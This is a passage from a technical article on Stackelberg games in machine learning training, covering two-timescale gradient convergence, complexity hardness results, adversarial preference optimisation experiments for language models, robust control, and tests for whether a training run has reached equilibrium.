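The coefficients form a stability matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2τ, −2τ). Such a system settles at zero exactly when its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and its determinant is positive. The trace is 1 − 2τ, and the determinant is −2τ + 4τ = 2τ, which is always positive. The players therefore settle at the Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when τ exceeds ½.

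| Speed ratio τ | Eigenvalues of the matrix | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | Spiral outwards |
| 0.5 | ± i | Circle zero forever |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | Spiral inwards |
| 2.9 | −2.4 ± 0.2i | Settle at close to the fastest rate |
| 10 | −1.1 and −17.9 | Settle without circling |

With a very fast follower, the slower eigenvalue approaches −1, the rate of gradient descent on V. At moderate ratios, the leader may move the wrong way for a while. If τ = 1, α = 0.1 and the players start at (1, 0), the leader drifts out to about 1.22 before the follower catches up and the leader turns back. For the updates to converge, the leader's step size must also stay below 1 − 1/(2τ), which is ½ when τ = 1.

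For the general quadratic game (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y² with positive c, the trace is −a − τc and the determinant is τ(ac + b²). The determinant is positive exactly when a + b²/c > 0, which is also the condition for V to have its minimum at zero. The trace is negative exactly when τ > −a/c. A fast enough follower therefore makes a Stackelberg equilibrium at zero stable even when the objective curves downward in x (a < 0). If a is zero or more, every speed ratio works, so small gradient steps converge in the game with a = c = 1 and b = 2, where full best responses diverge.

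### Local minimax points

Gradient steps only use information from around the players' current moves, so in a complicated game they can find local equilibria at best. Jin and colleagues define a local minimax point as a pair (x*, y*) for which, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′), where the maximum is over y′ within h(δ) of y*.

The left inequality means the follower can't gain by a small move. The right one means the leader can't gain by a small move once the follower has responded nearby. The follower's allowance h(δ) can be much larger than δ, but it must shrink to zero as δ does.

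The origin is a local minimax point of the second quadratic game, but not a local Nash equilibrium. With h(δ) = δ, the follower can respond to any small x with y′ = x, which brings the loss to ½x², no lower than the loss at the origin.

The best commitment overall need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the follower has two equally good replies, π and −π, and V has its minimum, 1. But if the follower is at π, the leader's slope is 0.2π, so a gradient step moves x below zero. The follower stays near π because a small move can't take it to the other peak.

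The run ends at x = −1 with the follower at about 2.94 and a loss of 0.39. A follower that searched its whole range would find the other peak and raise the loss to 1.65, so the leader ends with a worse commitment than it started with. Increasing τ doesn't help, because the follower only climbs the same peak faster. A developer can guard against this by restarting the follower from several points.

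### How fast the follower must be

Jin and colleagues show that as τ grows without limit, the stable points of the two-timescale update become the strict local minimax points, apart from possible exceptions where the follower's second derivatives are singular. "Strict" means that f curves downward in y and V curves upward in x. An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020) prove in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite one is enough. A sufficiently regular stationary point is stable for all τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point.

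One of their examples has two variables per player and splits into two separate quadratic games. The first has a = −v and c = v/2 for a positive constant v, so it is stable only if τ > 2. The second is stable at any τ. The whole game is therefore stable only if τ > 2, and a run with equal step sizes fails because of the first game alone.

To choose τ without knowing the equilibrium, a developer needs a bound that covers a whole class of games. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, give one based on the follower's condition number κ = L/μ, where L bounds the second derivatives of f near the equilibrium and μ is the smallest downward curvature in the follower's move. They prove that τ = 2κ guarantees local convergence with suitable step sizes, and that the 2 can be replaced by any constant above one.

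Their proof that a ratio of κ can fail uses the function

f(x, y) = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y².

This is the quadratic game with a = −L, b = L and c = μ, so its threshold is −a/c = L/μ = κ. Earlier work guaranteed convergence from any starting point to a nearly flat point of V, with a ratio of order κ². If κ = 1,000, the local result allows a ratio of 2,000 instead of one on the order of a million.

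The follower's step size can't exceed a limit of order 1/L, so a smaller ratio saves time by allowing larger leader steps. Li and colleagues find that the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio. At a ratio of 2κ, the method takes nearly the same number of steps as gradient descent on V would, without computing V. These are worst-case figures, and Li and colleagues also trained image generators successfully with equal step sizes. In the second quadratic game, κ = 1 and the guarantee requires a ratio of 2, although any ratio above ½ works.

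### When the follower's payoff is nearly flat

The bound grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The function f(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy, with both moves between −1 and 1, is linear in the follower's move y. Here V(x) = 2|x| − ½x², so the leader's best commitment is zero. But the stability matrix has rows (1, −2) and (2τ, 0), and its trace is 1 for every speed ratio τ, so no choice of τ makes zero stable.

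The extragradient method can help. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, then goes back and takes its real step with those gradients. In this game the method settles at zero if the leader's step size is 0.1 and the follower's is 1.25. It can't settle if the follower's step size is ¼ or less, however small the leader's is. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, find more generally that such methods need two different step sizes, one of which can't be arbitrarily small, to reach local minimax points. They also find that gradient methods often fail when the follower's second derivatives are singular. A developer who can change the game may do better to subtract a small quadratic penalty from the follower's payoff, as in the smoothed preference game. The penalty gives μ a known minimum.

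### Speed can decide who leads

Which player is slower can determine which game the updates solve. Swapping the players' roles in the second quadratic game gives

f(x, y) = x² − 2xy + ½y²,

again with both moves between −1 and 1. If the leader commits to x = 0, the follower can raise the loss from 0 to ½ by moving to either end of its range, so (0, 0) is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. But if the follower had to commit first, the leader would answer with x = y, the loss would be −½y², and the follower would choose y = 0. The point (0, 0) is thus the equilibrium of the game with the order of play reversed.

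The trace is now τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so simultaneous steps settle at (0, 0) whenever τ is below 2, including at equal speeds. The developer would see a loss of 0, although the leader's worst case at x = 0 is ½. Raising τ above 2 makes (0, 0) unstable. Fiez and Ratliff prove that a large enough finite τ also destabilizes any other stable stationary point that isn't a strict local minimax point.

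### Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent

Formenti and colleagues give a two-timescale method whose convergence doesn't depend on starting near the equilibrium. It applies to games like theirs, in which the follower sees the prompt x and the leader's response y before writing a reply y′. As before, u is the follower's utility, and τ_L and τ_F are the penalty weights, not speed ratios. Write α_L and α_F for the step sizes. The follower's update is

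ω_new(y′|x, y) ∝ ω(y′|x, y)^(1 − α_F τ_F) · ω_ref(y′|x, y)^(α_F τ_F) · exp(α_F u(x, y, y′)).

This mixes the current policy with the reference policy and then shifts probability towards replies with higher utility. The leader first computes what each response currently costs it:

r(x, y) = Σ ω(y′|x, y) u(x, y, y′) − τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where the sum is over replies and the KL term compares the two distributions of replies to y. It then shifts probability towards cheaper responses:

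π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 − α_L τ_L) · π_ref(y|x)^(α_L τ_L) · exp(−α_L r(x, y)).

The step sizes must satisfy 0 < α_L τ_L < α_F τ_F ≤ 1, which makes the follower the faster player. Formenti and colleagues prove that both policies then converge to the game's unique equilibrium, whose closed form appeared earlier. After t steps, the KL divergence between the follower's policy and its equilibrium policy is at most a constant times (1 − α_F τ_F)^t. For the leader, the bound is a constant times (1 − α_L τ_L)^t. These bounds apply to the final policies, so a developer can release the last leader instead of a random mixture of all the leaders the run produced.

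The proof is short because the follower's update doesn't contain the leader's policy. The follower sees the response the leader actually wrote, so it faces a separate problem for each prompt and response, with fixed utilities. The leader's policy affects how often each of these problems comes up but not its solution. Taking logarithms of the follower's update gives

log ω_new − log ω* = (1 − α_F τ_F)(log ω − log ω*) + a constant,

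where ω* is the equilibrium policy and the constant only keeps the probabilities summing to one. The follower's error therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step, whatever the leader does.

The leader's error follows the same kind of equation, plus a term for the error in its cost estimates. This estimation error is τ_F times the KL divergence between the follower's current policy and ω*, so it shrinks as the follower converges. There is no feedback loop that could make the players overshoot each other.

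Formenti and colleagues state the theorem for runs that start at the reference policies. The same argument works, with different constants, from any start that gives every response and reply a positive probability. It also implies that both players' errors shrink to zero even if the follower is slower than the leader, although the follower's rate then limits the leader's. In the second quadratic game, by contrast, the players diverge if the follower is too slow, because each player's slope depends on the other's move.

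In the earlier example with responses A and B, the leader plays B with probability 0.98 at equilibrium when both penalties are 0.1. Let α_F τ_F = 0.5 and α_L τ_L = 0.1, and start both players at their uniform reference policies. The leader's policy doesn't change in the first step, because A and B do equally well against a follower that replies at random. The follower then learns to exploit A, and the probability of B rises to 0.91 after 10 steps and 0.97 after 20.

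The method also covers Pásztor and colleagues' game. The repaired preference game lacks the key property because the pairs the adversary should attack depend on the policy's gaps, so its convergence relies on damping instead.

### What neural networks lose

Language models differ from the theorem's tabular setting in two ways, both of which reintroduce the feedback that the setting excludes. They train on sampled responses instead of updating every entry at each step, so the leader's policy determines which replies the follower trains on, and the follower may stay weak against responses the leader rarely generates. They also share parameters across responses, so an update that improves the reply to one response can worsen the reply to another.

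Formenti and colleagues' neural version keeps the follower faster than the leader but has no convergence theorem. In their preliminary experiments, training was very sensitive to the learning rates and often became unstable. They addressed this by gradually raising the speed ratio at the start of each run.

### Why no fast method can work for every game

When a single player minimises a smooth, bounded loss, each small gradient step lowers the loss, and the total decrease is limited. Gradient descent therefore reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. With two players, the follower's steps can undo the leader's progress, so in general no single quantity falls throughout the run.

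Complexity theory makes the difference precise through PPAD, the class behind the earlier hardness result for retraining. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. The network is too large to write down, but a short program lists the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist because the path from the given start has to end somewhere, but following that path could take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into End-of-the-Line, and a problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

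Earlier hardness proofs for two-player optimisation relied on a coupled constraint that kept the players' moves close together. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removes that requirement. Each player's variables range independently between 0 and 1, and the task is to find a pair of moves at which neither player's gradient gives an improvement of more than ε. The paper proves that this task is PPAD-hard. It calls such a pair a local min-max point, but the pair is only an approximate stationary point and need not be a local minimax point in the sense of Jin and colleagues.

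Their payoff encodes a logic circuit whose consistent settings are hard to find. At any stationary point, either every gate computes correctly, which solves the circuit problem, or the players' moves nearly coincide at some gate, which solves a different PPAD-hard problem. An efficient method for finding stationary points would therefore solve one of the two problems.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for simpler payoffs: quadratics over a hypercube, even when no variable appears squared and each appears in at most three terms. The required accuracy only has to grow polynomially with the number of variables, so the hardness doesn't depend on requiring extreme precision.

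The difficulty is milder, but remains, when each player has one variable. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove that any deterministic method that only evaluates the payoff and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore raises this lower bound about tenfold. For games with many variables, they cite another 2026 result in which the number of evaluations grows exponentially. These limits hold whether or not PPAD problems have efficient algorithms.

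### What hardness means for a particular run

These theorems show that there are games that no efficient method can solve. They don't establish how common such games are, and a payoff built to encode a circuit may have little in common with a loss on images or text. The theorems are also consistent with the local results of Li and colleagues, which assume that a run starts close to an equilibrium. It is easy to check whether a run has settled at a stationary point, because this requires only the two gradients at that point.

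Unless PPAD problems have efficient algorithms, the theorems rule out a proof that some update rule quickly reaches a stationary point in every smooth game. A proof of fast convergence must therefore use some special property of the game. Formenti and colleagues use the fact that the follower faces a separate, fixed problem for each response. Another useful property is a payoff that is concave in the follower's move. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the time needed is then polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/ε, even if the payoff isn't convex in the leader's move. The payoff in the smoothed preference game is concave in the attack weights, even when the leader is a neural network, but the payoff generally isn't concave in the attacker's move when the attacker perturbs the inputs of a deep network.

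Convergence can be guaranteed without special structure if speed is not required. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that starts at a fixed corner of the hypercube and, under mild conditions, reaches a local equilibrium of simultaneous play. It adjusts the variables one at a time, moving along a curve on which the conditions already met for earlier variables still hold, and it sometimes has to return to a variable it had finished with. The proof that it ends resembles the argument for End-of-the-Line. The path can't return to a place it has left, so it must stop at a solution, but this argument puts no useful limit on the path's length. Each step also uses second derivatives to find a direction that satisfies up to n − 1 equations in n variables, which is impractical for a large network.

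Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the method on a game where gradient descent-ascent ends up in the same cycle from every start they tried except zero itself. Near zero, the payoff is approximately −5x² + 6xy − y², the quadratic game with a = −10, b = 6 and c = 2. Since a + b²/c = 8, zero is a strict local minimax point, and the threshold −a/c is 5. A follower more than five times as fast as the leader would therefore make zero stable under small gradient steps, at least from nearby starts. When a run cycles, raising the speed ratio is a much easier first remedy than using a method with a global guarantee.

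## What trained language models and control policies have shown

Most experiments on these games measure how well the trained policies perform, not whether training converged. A policy can score well on a benchmark even if its training run never came near an equilibrium, or if the adversary had no influence on the run.

### From the SGPO game to a training algorithm

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SGPO with an algorithm called Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO). It starts from 2,000 pairs of responses with reliable preference labels, about 3.3% of a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and trains a policy on them with DPO. The policy then labels further data itself. Each round has four steps:

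1. The policy writes two responses to each new prompt, and labels the one with the higher implied reward as preferred.
2. The algorithm computes the preference gap of each pair.
3. A solver looks for the worst distribution of gaps within Wasserstein distance ε.
4. The policy trains on the pairs, using weights from the solver's answer.

Because the policy labels each new pair itself, the pair's gap starts at zero or above even when the label is wrong. Ordinary DPO then widens the gap, which makes the policy more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct judgments. An adversary that lowers some of the gaps could counteract this by treating those labels as doubtful.

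The solver makes the worst case computable by replacing the loss −log σ with the maximum of K straight lines. An early preprint of the work, *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), calls this function concave, although it is convex. The error is harmless because the theorem behind the solver also covers such maxima.

The choice of lines is a bigger problem. The preprint gives the formula

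ℓ_k(z) = −(K/k)(z − k/K) − log(k/K), for k = 1, …, K.

These lines are tangents to −log z at z = 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. They approximate the loss well if z is the probability σ(gap), but the program applies them to the gap itself. The lines are supposed to lie below the loss everywhere, yet with K = 6 and a gap of zero, the highest line gives 2.79, while the true loss is 0.69. If the runs used probabilities, the lines were suitable, but ε then limited the average change in probability rather than in the gap.

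The solver handles the data in groups, usually of 100 pairs, because a single program for tens of thousands of pairs would take too long. Each group has its own budget, and the adversary can't move unused budget to a more vulnerable group. With ε = 0.01, it can move the gaps in a group of 100 by a total of 1. The combined distribution still lies within the Wasserstein ball, but the adversary is weaker than one that can divide a single budget across all the data.

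The last step of the printed algorithm cancels the solver's changes. If the solver leaves 90% of a pair's weight at its current gap and moves 10% to a lower one, the policy update adds the two parts back together, which gives unweighted DPO.

The code behind the reported runs may have used different weights. For example, multiplying each part by the slope of its line would give weaker pairs more influence. Running the code twice with the same random seed, once with ε = 0 and once with ε = 0.01, would test this. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the two policies should match apart from numerical error.

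### SSAPO's benchmark scores

Chu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts, and LLaMA-3-8B for two. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares the policy's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. Judges tend to favor longer responses, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

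The closest baseline, SPA, also starts from 2,000 labelled pairs and lets the policy label the rest, but has no adversary. These are the scores in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization*:

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral, repeated DPO with an external reward model | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
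| Mistral, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| LLaMA, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 20.61% | 18.04% | not given |
| LLaMA, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
| LLaMA, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

SSAPO's advantage on AlpacaEval is large for both models. On MT-Bench, it scored higher than SPA with LLaMA but lower than both SPA and plain DPO with Mistral. The preprint nevertheless presents the MT-Bench scores as confirming the improvement. Most of the baseline scores come from the SPA paper, not from new runs, so differences in training setup may also have affected the comparison.

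The preprint also compares the 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy with the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, which has a length-controlled win rate of 21.4%. The smaller policy scored higher, but this more likely reflects how AlpacaEval scores responses than a general advantage over the larger model.

### How much did the adversary contribute?

The best evidence about the adversary comes from varying ε in the Mistral runs. At ε = 0, the adversary can't change the self-labelled data, so SSAPO becomes DPO on that data.

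| Radius ε | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.76% | 26.58% |
| 0.01 | 24.44% | 35.82% |
| 0.03 | 22.42% | 32.30% |
| 0.05 | 23.20% | 32.92% |
| 0.1 | 19.78% | 25.84% |

On Mistral, SSAPO without an adversary beats SPA's published score by 4.4 points, nearly half of its 9.1-point advantage with one. Those 4.4 points must come from other differences between the two training procedures, and at most the remaining 4.7 could come from the adversary. There is no such breakdown for LLaMA because Chu and colleagues varied the settings only on Mistral to save computation.

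Even the 4.7 points are uncertain, because with 805 instructions the standard error of a win rate near 24% is about 1.5 points, before counting variation between training runs. The differences among the three middle radii are therefore too small to rank them. The headline Mistral score is also the highest of the five and was selected on the same benchmark used to report it, so it probably overstates what another run with ε = 0.01 would achieve.

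The scores alone can't show whether the pattern in this table is real. If the runs used the printed weights, ε had no effect on training and all the differences are due to chance. If they used other weights, the pattern could be real, since a moderate adversary might help while a strong one makes the policy too cautious.

The results with different numbers of straight lines give a reason to suspect chance. The length-controlled win rate was 22.89% with five lines, 23.20% with six and 19.05% with seven. If the lines apply to probabilities, six lines come within about 0.010 of the true loss for probabilities between one half and one, and seven come within about 0.009. Such a small improvement is unlikely to cause the four-point drop from six lines to seven. The preprint suggests that more lines may complicate the optimisation or amplify small errors, but it doesn't test either explanation.

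Larger groups gave better scores but took much longer to solve:

| Pairs per group | Solver time | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 minutes | 13.70% | 10.00% |
| 200 | 206 minutes | 14.81% | 11.74% |
| 300 | 630 minutes | 16.95% | 14.91% |

One would expect this order if a more capable adversary helped. But groups of 100 are also the default elsewhere in the preprint, where Mistral scores 24.44% or 23.20%. In this table, the same group size gives 13.70%, which is below SPA and below SSAPO without an adversary. These runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps by using fewer rounds, so one can't combine their results with the others.

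Three different sets of initial labelled pairs gave similar length-controlled win rates, from 22.43% to 23.75%, all well above SPA's. The raw win rates varied more, from 24.47% to 32.92%, and rose with average response length. The set with the highest raw rate led to responses 61% longer than the set with the lowest. The length-controlled rate is therefore better for comparing methods.

None of these experiments measures convergence. SSAPO's scores rose over the first two rounds, but each round also added thousands of new pairs. Since the game depends on the data, the equilibrium may have moved each time. Even on fixed data, three rounds would probably be too few to converge. If the error shrank by a factor of 0.85 per round, as calculated earlier for the repaired game, 61% of it would remain after three rounds.

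### Training two models to find disagreement

The adversary in Formenti and colleagues' disagreement game demonstrably affects the outcome. Their main experiment tested whether the game finds comparisons that the preference models get wrong.

Formenti and colleagues built the leader, the follower and the preference models from the same small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the preference labels in place of people. They trained five preference models on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons each, then kept them fixed while the leader and follower trained for 500 steps.

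They first checked whether disagreement among the five predictions, measured by their variance, is a sign of error, and found it informative but far from reliable. On 37,614 comparisons that the preference models hadn't seen, the average of the five predictions favored the wrong response 24.3% of the time, judged by the larger model's labels. The error rate was 40.6% among the tenth of comparisons with the highest variance and 8.0% among the tenth with the lowest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time.

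Another measure detected errors in existing data better but would have been a poor payoff for the follower. It is highest when the average prediction is exactly one half, and the error rate among the top-scoring tenth of comparisons was 47.5%. But a follower could always reach the maximum by copying the leader's response, because every preference model gives two identical responses equal chances. The leader could not prevent this, and the search would produce useless comparisons. Variance avoids this problem because it is zero when all the models predict one half.

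Formenti and colleagues compared the trained leader and follower with their untrained versions on new prompts. They flagged a comparison if its variance was higher than that of 90% of the untrained pair's comparisons. They then collected 11 verdicts from the larger model on each of 1,600 comparisons per pair to see which flagged comparisons were real errors.

| Measure | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
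|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| Share of comparisons flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Share flagged and confirmed as errors | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Share flagged and confirmed as clear errors | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Share in error, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong. The improvement was proportionally larger for clear errors, where the larger model preferred the other response in at least nine of the 11 verdicts. With a stricter threshold that only 5% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded, the share that were both flagged and wrong rose from 1.9% to 8.0%.

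The last row complicates the result. The untrained pair made more errors overall but did not flag most of them. Near-ties may account for some of these errors, because a six-to-five split in verdicts was enough to count as a preference.

### Does the game save labels?

The benefit of training depends on whether generating comparisons or labelling them is the main expense. Among the trained pair's flagged comparisons, 29.7% were errors. For the untrained pair, the figures in the table imply that about 44% were. A developer who wants to find 100 errors would therefore need roughly the following:

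| | Comparisons to generate | Flagged comparisons to label |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 2,270 | 230 |
| Trained pair | 1,040 | 340 |

The trained pair needs fewer than half as many generated comparisons but about 50% more labels. Human labels usually cost far more than text from a small model, so on these figures the developer would do better to generate more comparisons with the untrained models and label only the flagged ones. This also holds for clear errors, which make up about 26% of the untrained pair's flagged comparisons and 21% of the trained pair's. The stricter 5% threshold narrows the difference, with errors making up about 38% of the untrained pair's flagged comparisons and 31% of the trained pair's.

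The errors that the trained models find may still be more valuable. Optimising a policy against a preference model pushes the policy towards responses that the model overrates, and an adversarial search may find similar weaknesses. One could test this by retraining the preference models on equal numbers of labels from each source and comparing how hard they are to exploit. Formenti and colleagues note that they have not yet established whether correcting the errors makes the preference models more robust.

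### Starting the two players at the same speed

Raising the learning rates gradually, the usual remedy for unstable training, didn't stabilize the preliminary runs, so Formenti and colleagues also gradually raised the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's. Over the first 50 steps, the leader's rate rose linearly from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the follower's rose from 1 to 2.5 times the leader's.

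| Step | Leader's rate | Speed ratio | Follower's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.75 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 and later | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 20.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

They tried warm-ups of 15, 20 and 50 steps and follower rates of 20, 30 and 50 millionths, and chose these settings by considering both stability and the share of flagged comparisons. They chose the longest warm-up and the lowest follower rate, so an even longer warm-up or a smaller ratio might have worked better.

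The ratio of 2.5 isn't directly comparable with the speed ratios in the convergence theorems for gradient methods, because those theorems assume that each step is proportional to the gradient. Formenti and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a player with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. A developer using AdamW can't work out the right ratio from the curvature of the payoff alone, and will probably have to find it by experiment.

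The penalty for leaving the reference policy was also much weaker than in the earlier worked examples. Its coefficient was 0.0005, and the payoff was four times the variance. Always choosing replies to which the reference policy gives a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ would incur a penalty of 0.025, or 0.00625 in units of variance. The trained pair's average variance was 0.0139, so the penalty did not rule out some very unusual replies. The weak penalty gives the adversary more freedom but does less to stabilise training.

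During training, the share of flagged comparisons rose from about 10% to about 50%, with a sharp increase after about 200 steps and large swings between batches. The search became more productive, but we can't infer from this whether the leader was approaching its best commitment. The payoff depends on both the follower's progress and the leader's, so disagreement can rise because the follower is learning, even while the leader's worst case is improving.

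### What the leader and follower gain from each other

To test whether the players benefit from training together, Formenti and colleagues trained a follower against a leader that never changed. This follower did worse than the one from the full game, in which both players trained, on all four overall measures of IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. A changing leader therefore appears to discourage tricks that a follower might learn against a fixed one.

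The other experiment compared Formenti and colleagues' leader with policies trained to produce preferred responses. The larger model picked their leader's responses 54.89% of the time against a policy from Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks the equilibrium of a simultaneous game, and 50.70% of the time against the leader from Pásztor and colleagues' game (SLHF). Their leader kept up with these policies even though it learned only to avoid disagreement and they were trained directly on preferences.

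Pásztor and colleagues trained language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and found that a trained follower could improve the outputs of other model families without further training. This supports using the follower as an editor, but a follower can improve outputs without being a best response to the leader.

A theorem shows that Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent, which also uses a faster follower, makes the final policies converge, rather than only an average over the run, in the tabular game with penalties on both players.

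### Control policies that an adversary can destabilise

The evidence from robot control is older and includes a kind of failure that language models don't have. A controller that works in ordinary conditions may fail to keep the system stable when an adversary disturbs it. The loss is then infinite, and the leader has no useful gradient to learn from.

Zhang, Hu and Başar studied this problem in 2020 for linear systems with quadratic costs. A one-variable example shows how it arises. Let s be the distance of a machine from its target. At each step, the controller moves the machine by −ks and the adversary moves it by ls, so the next distance is (1 − k + l)s. The controller's cost is the sum of s² over all steps. The adversary wants this sum to be large, but pays 9 times the square of each of its own moves. Starting from s = 1, the adversary's total payoff is

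(1 − 9l²) / (1 − (1 − k + l)²),

as long as the machine keeps approaching its target.

| Adversary's strength l | Payoff against k = 0.2 | Payoff against k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 1.42 |
| 0.19 | 33.9 | 1.29 |
| 0.199 | 322 | 1.26 |

Both controllers bring the machine to its target when there is no adversary. Against the controller with k = 0.2, the adversary's payoff grows without limit as l approaches 0.2, where the machine stops moving toward the target. Against the one with k = 0.5, the adversary does best at about l = 0.09, and the machine remains stable. Destabilising the machine is worthwhile for the adversary when k is below ⅓, but above that the penalty for the necessary pushes is too large.

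If training starts at k = 0.2, the outcome depends on the update schedule. The adversary may destabilise the machine if it takes many steps before the controller replies, but an early reply may raise k past ⅓ in time to prevent this. Giving the follower more time helps in many of the games discussed earlier, but it can be harmful here because the follower has no best response to the initial policy and so cannot converge to one.

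Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the standard practice of alternating updates can produce a destabilising policy if the initial policy isn't robust enough. They also proved that if the initial policy is already stable against the adversary, a method with an inner and an outer loop reaches the optimal cost and keeps the system stable throughout. A developer should therefore find a robustly stable controller first, or begin with a weak adversary and strengthen it gradually.

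Later work on control used the Stackelberg order to make training steadier. Huang and colleagues let the leader's gradient account for the adversary's response, and reported more stable training and more robust policies in simulated robot control and highway merging. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues introduced ERNIE, a method for teams of learning agents that penalises policies whose actions change too much when an adversary slightly alters their observations. They found that this penalty could itself destabilise training, and recast it as a Stackelberg game to reduce the instability. They tested the method on simulated traffic lights and simple tasks with moving particles. Both groups' experiments support including the follower's reaction in the leader's update, but steadier training and better test performance don't establish that the final policy was an equilibrium.

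## Testing whether a run has reached an equilibrium

Training losses do not reliably show whether a run has reached an equilibrium, because each player's loss depends on an opponent that keeps changing. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*. A GAN's leader is a generator that produces artificial data, and its follower is a discriminator trained to distinguish that data from real data. On one small dataset, the average losses were much lower when training diverged than when it converged.

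A developer can get better evidence from five tests, starting with the strength of the follower because the other tests rely on it.

### New followers against a frozen leader

The follower's gap is the extra loss that a best response would cause, compared with the current follower:

V(x) − f(x, y).

To estimate V(x), a developer stops updating the leader and trains several new followers against it, from different starting points and with more compute than the original follower had. The developer should pick the follower that causes the highest loss on one set of data and use its loss on another set as the estimate, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high.

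In the first quadratic game with a = c = 1 and b = 2, the follower's gap is ½(y − 2x)². At (x, y) = (1, 1.8) the gap is 0.02, so the current loss of 2.48 is close to 2.5, the worst case for x = 1. But the leader's best commitment has a worst case of 0. A small gap for the follower therefore means that the measured loss is close to the worst case for the leader's current choice, which may still be high.

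New followers need starting points that are far apart. In the earlier game with payoff 0.2xy − cos y, the follower's gap is 1.26 at the end of the run, but a new follower that starts near the old one finds no gap.

Research on game-playing agents uses the same test to measure exploitability, the amount an opponent can gain against a fixed policy. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact best responses in two small poker games, and trains a new opponent at each checkpoint in games too large for exact computation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against Solly won about 1.0 unit per round against its 10,000-step checkpoint and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly became harder to exploit, though a better opponent might win more than 0.25.

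A trained follower can only underestimate V, apart from measurement noise, so a weak adversary makes any leader look settled. Suppose the original follower in the quadratic game is stuck at y = 0.5. The leader's best response is x = −1, where the follower's true gap is 3.125. A new follower that moves only a tenth of the way to its best response finds a gap of 0.59.

One check is to train followers with different methods and compare their results. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three learning methods and takes the highest result. Each learner's result changed by less than 1% over its last 50 iterations, and two of the methods recovered at least 94% of the value found by the third. This makes undertraining less likely, but all three could still miss the same attack. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) similarly notes that in motion planning, a restricted class of adversaries may not cover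 every attack the rules allow. Some of the new followers should therefore be less restricted than the original.

The result also depends on how long the test adversary is trained. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) reports that an adversary could learn to exploit self-play policies in, on average, less than 60% as many training steps as those policies had used, compared with 3% in earlier work. A leader that has learned to resist one adversary still needs testing against new ones. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), further training protected an agent from an opponent that won by confusing it, but a new opponent learned to win by tripping it.

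### A retrained leader against a frozen follower

The leader's gap is the amount by which the leader could lower its loss if the follower didn't respond:

f(x, y) − min_{x′} f(x′, y).

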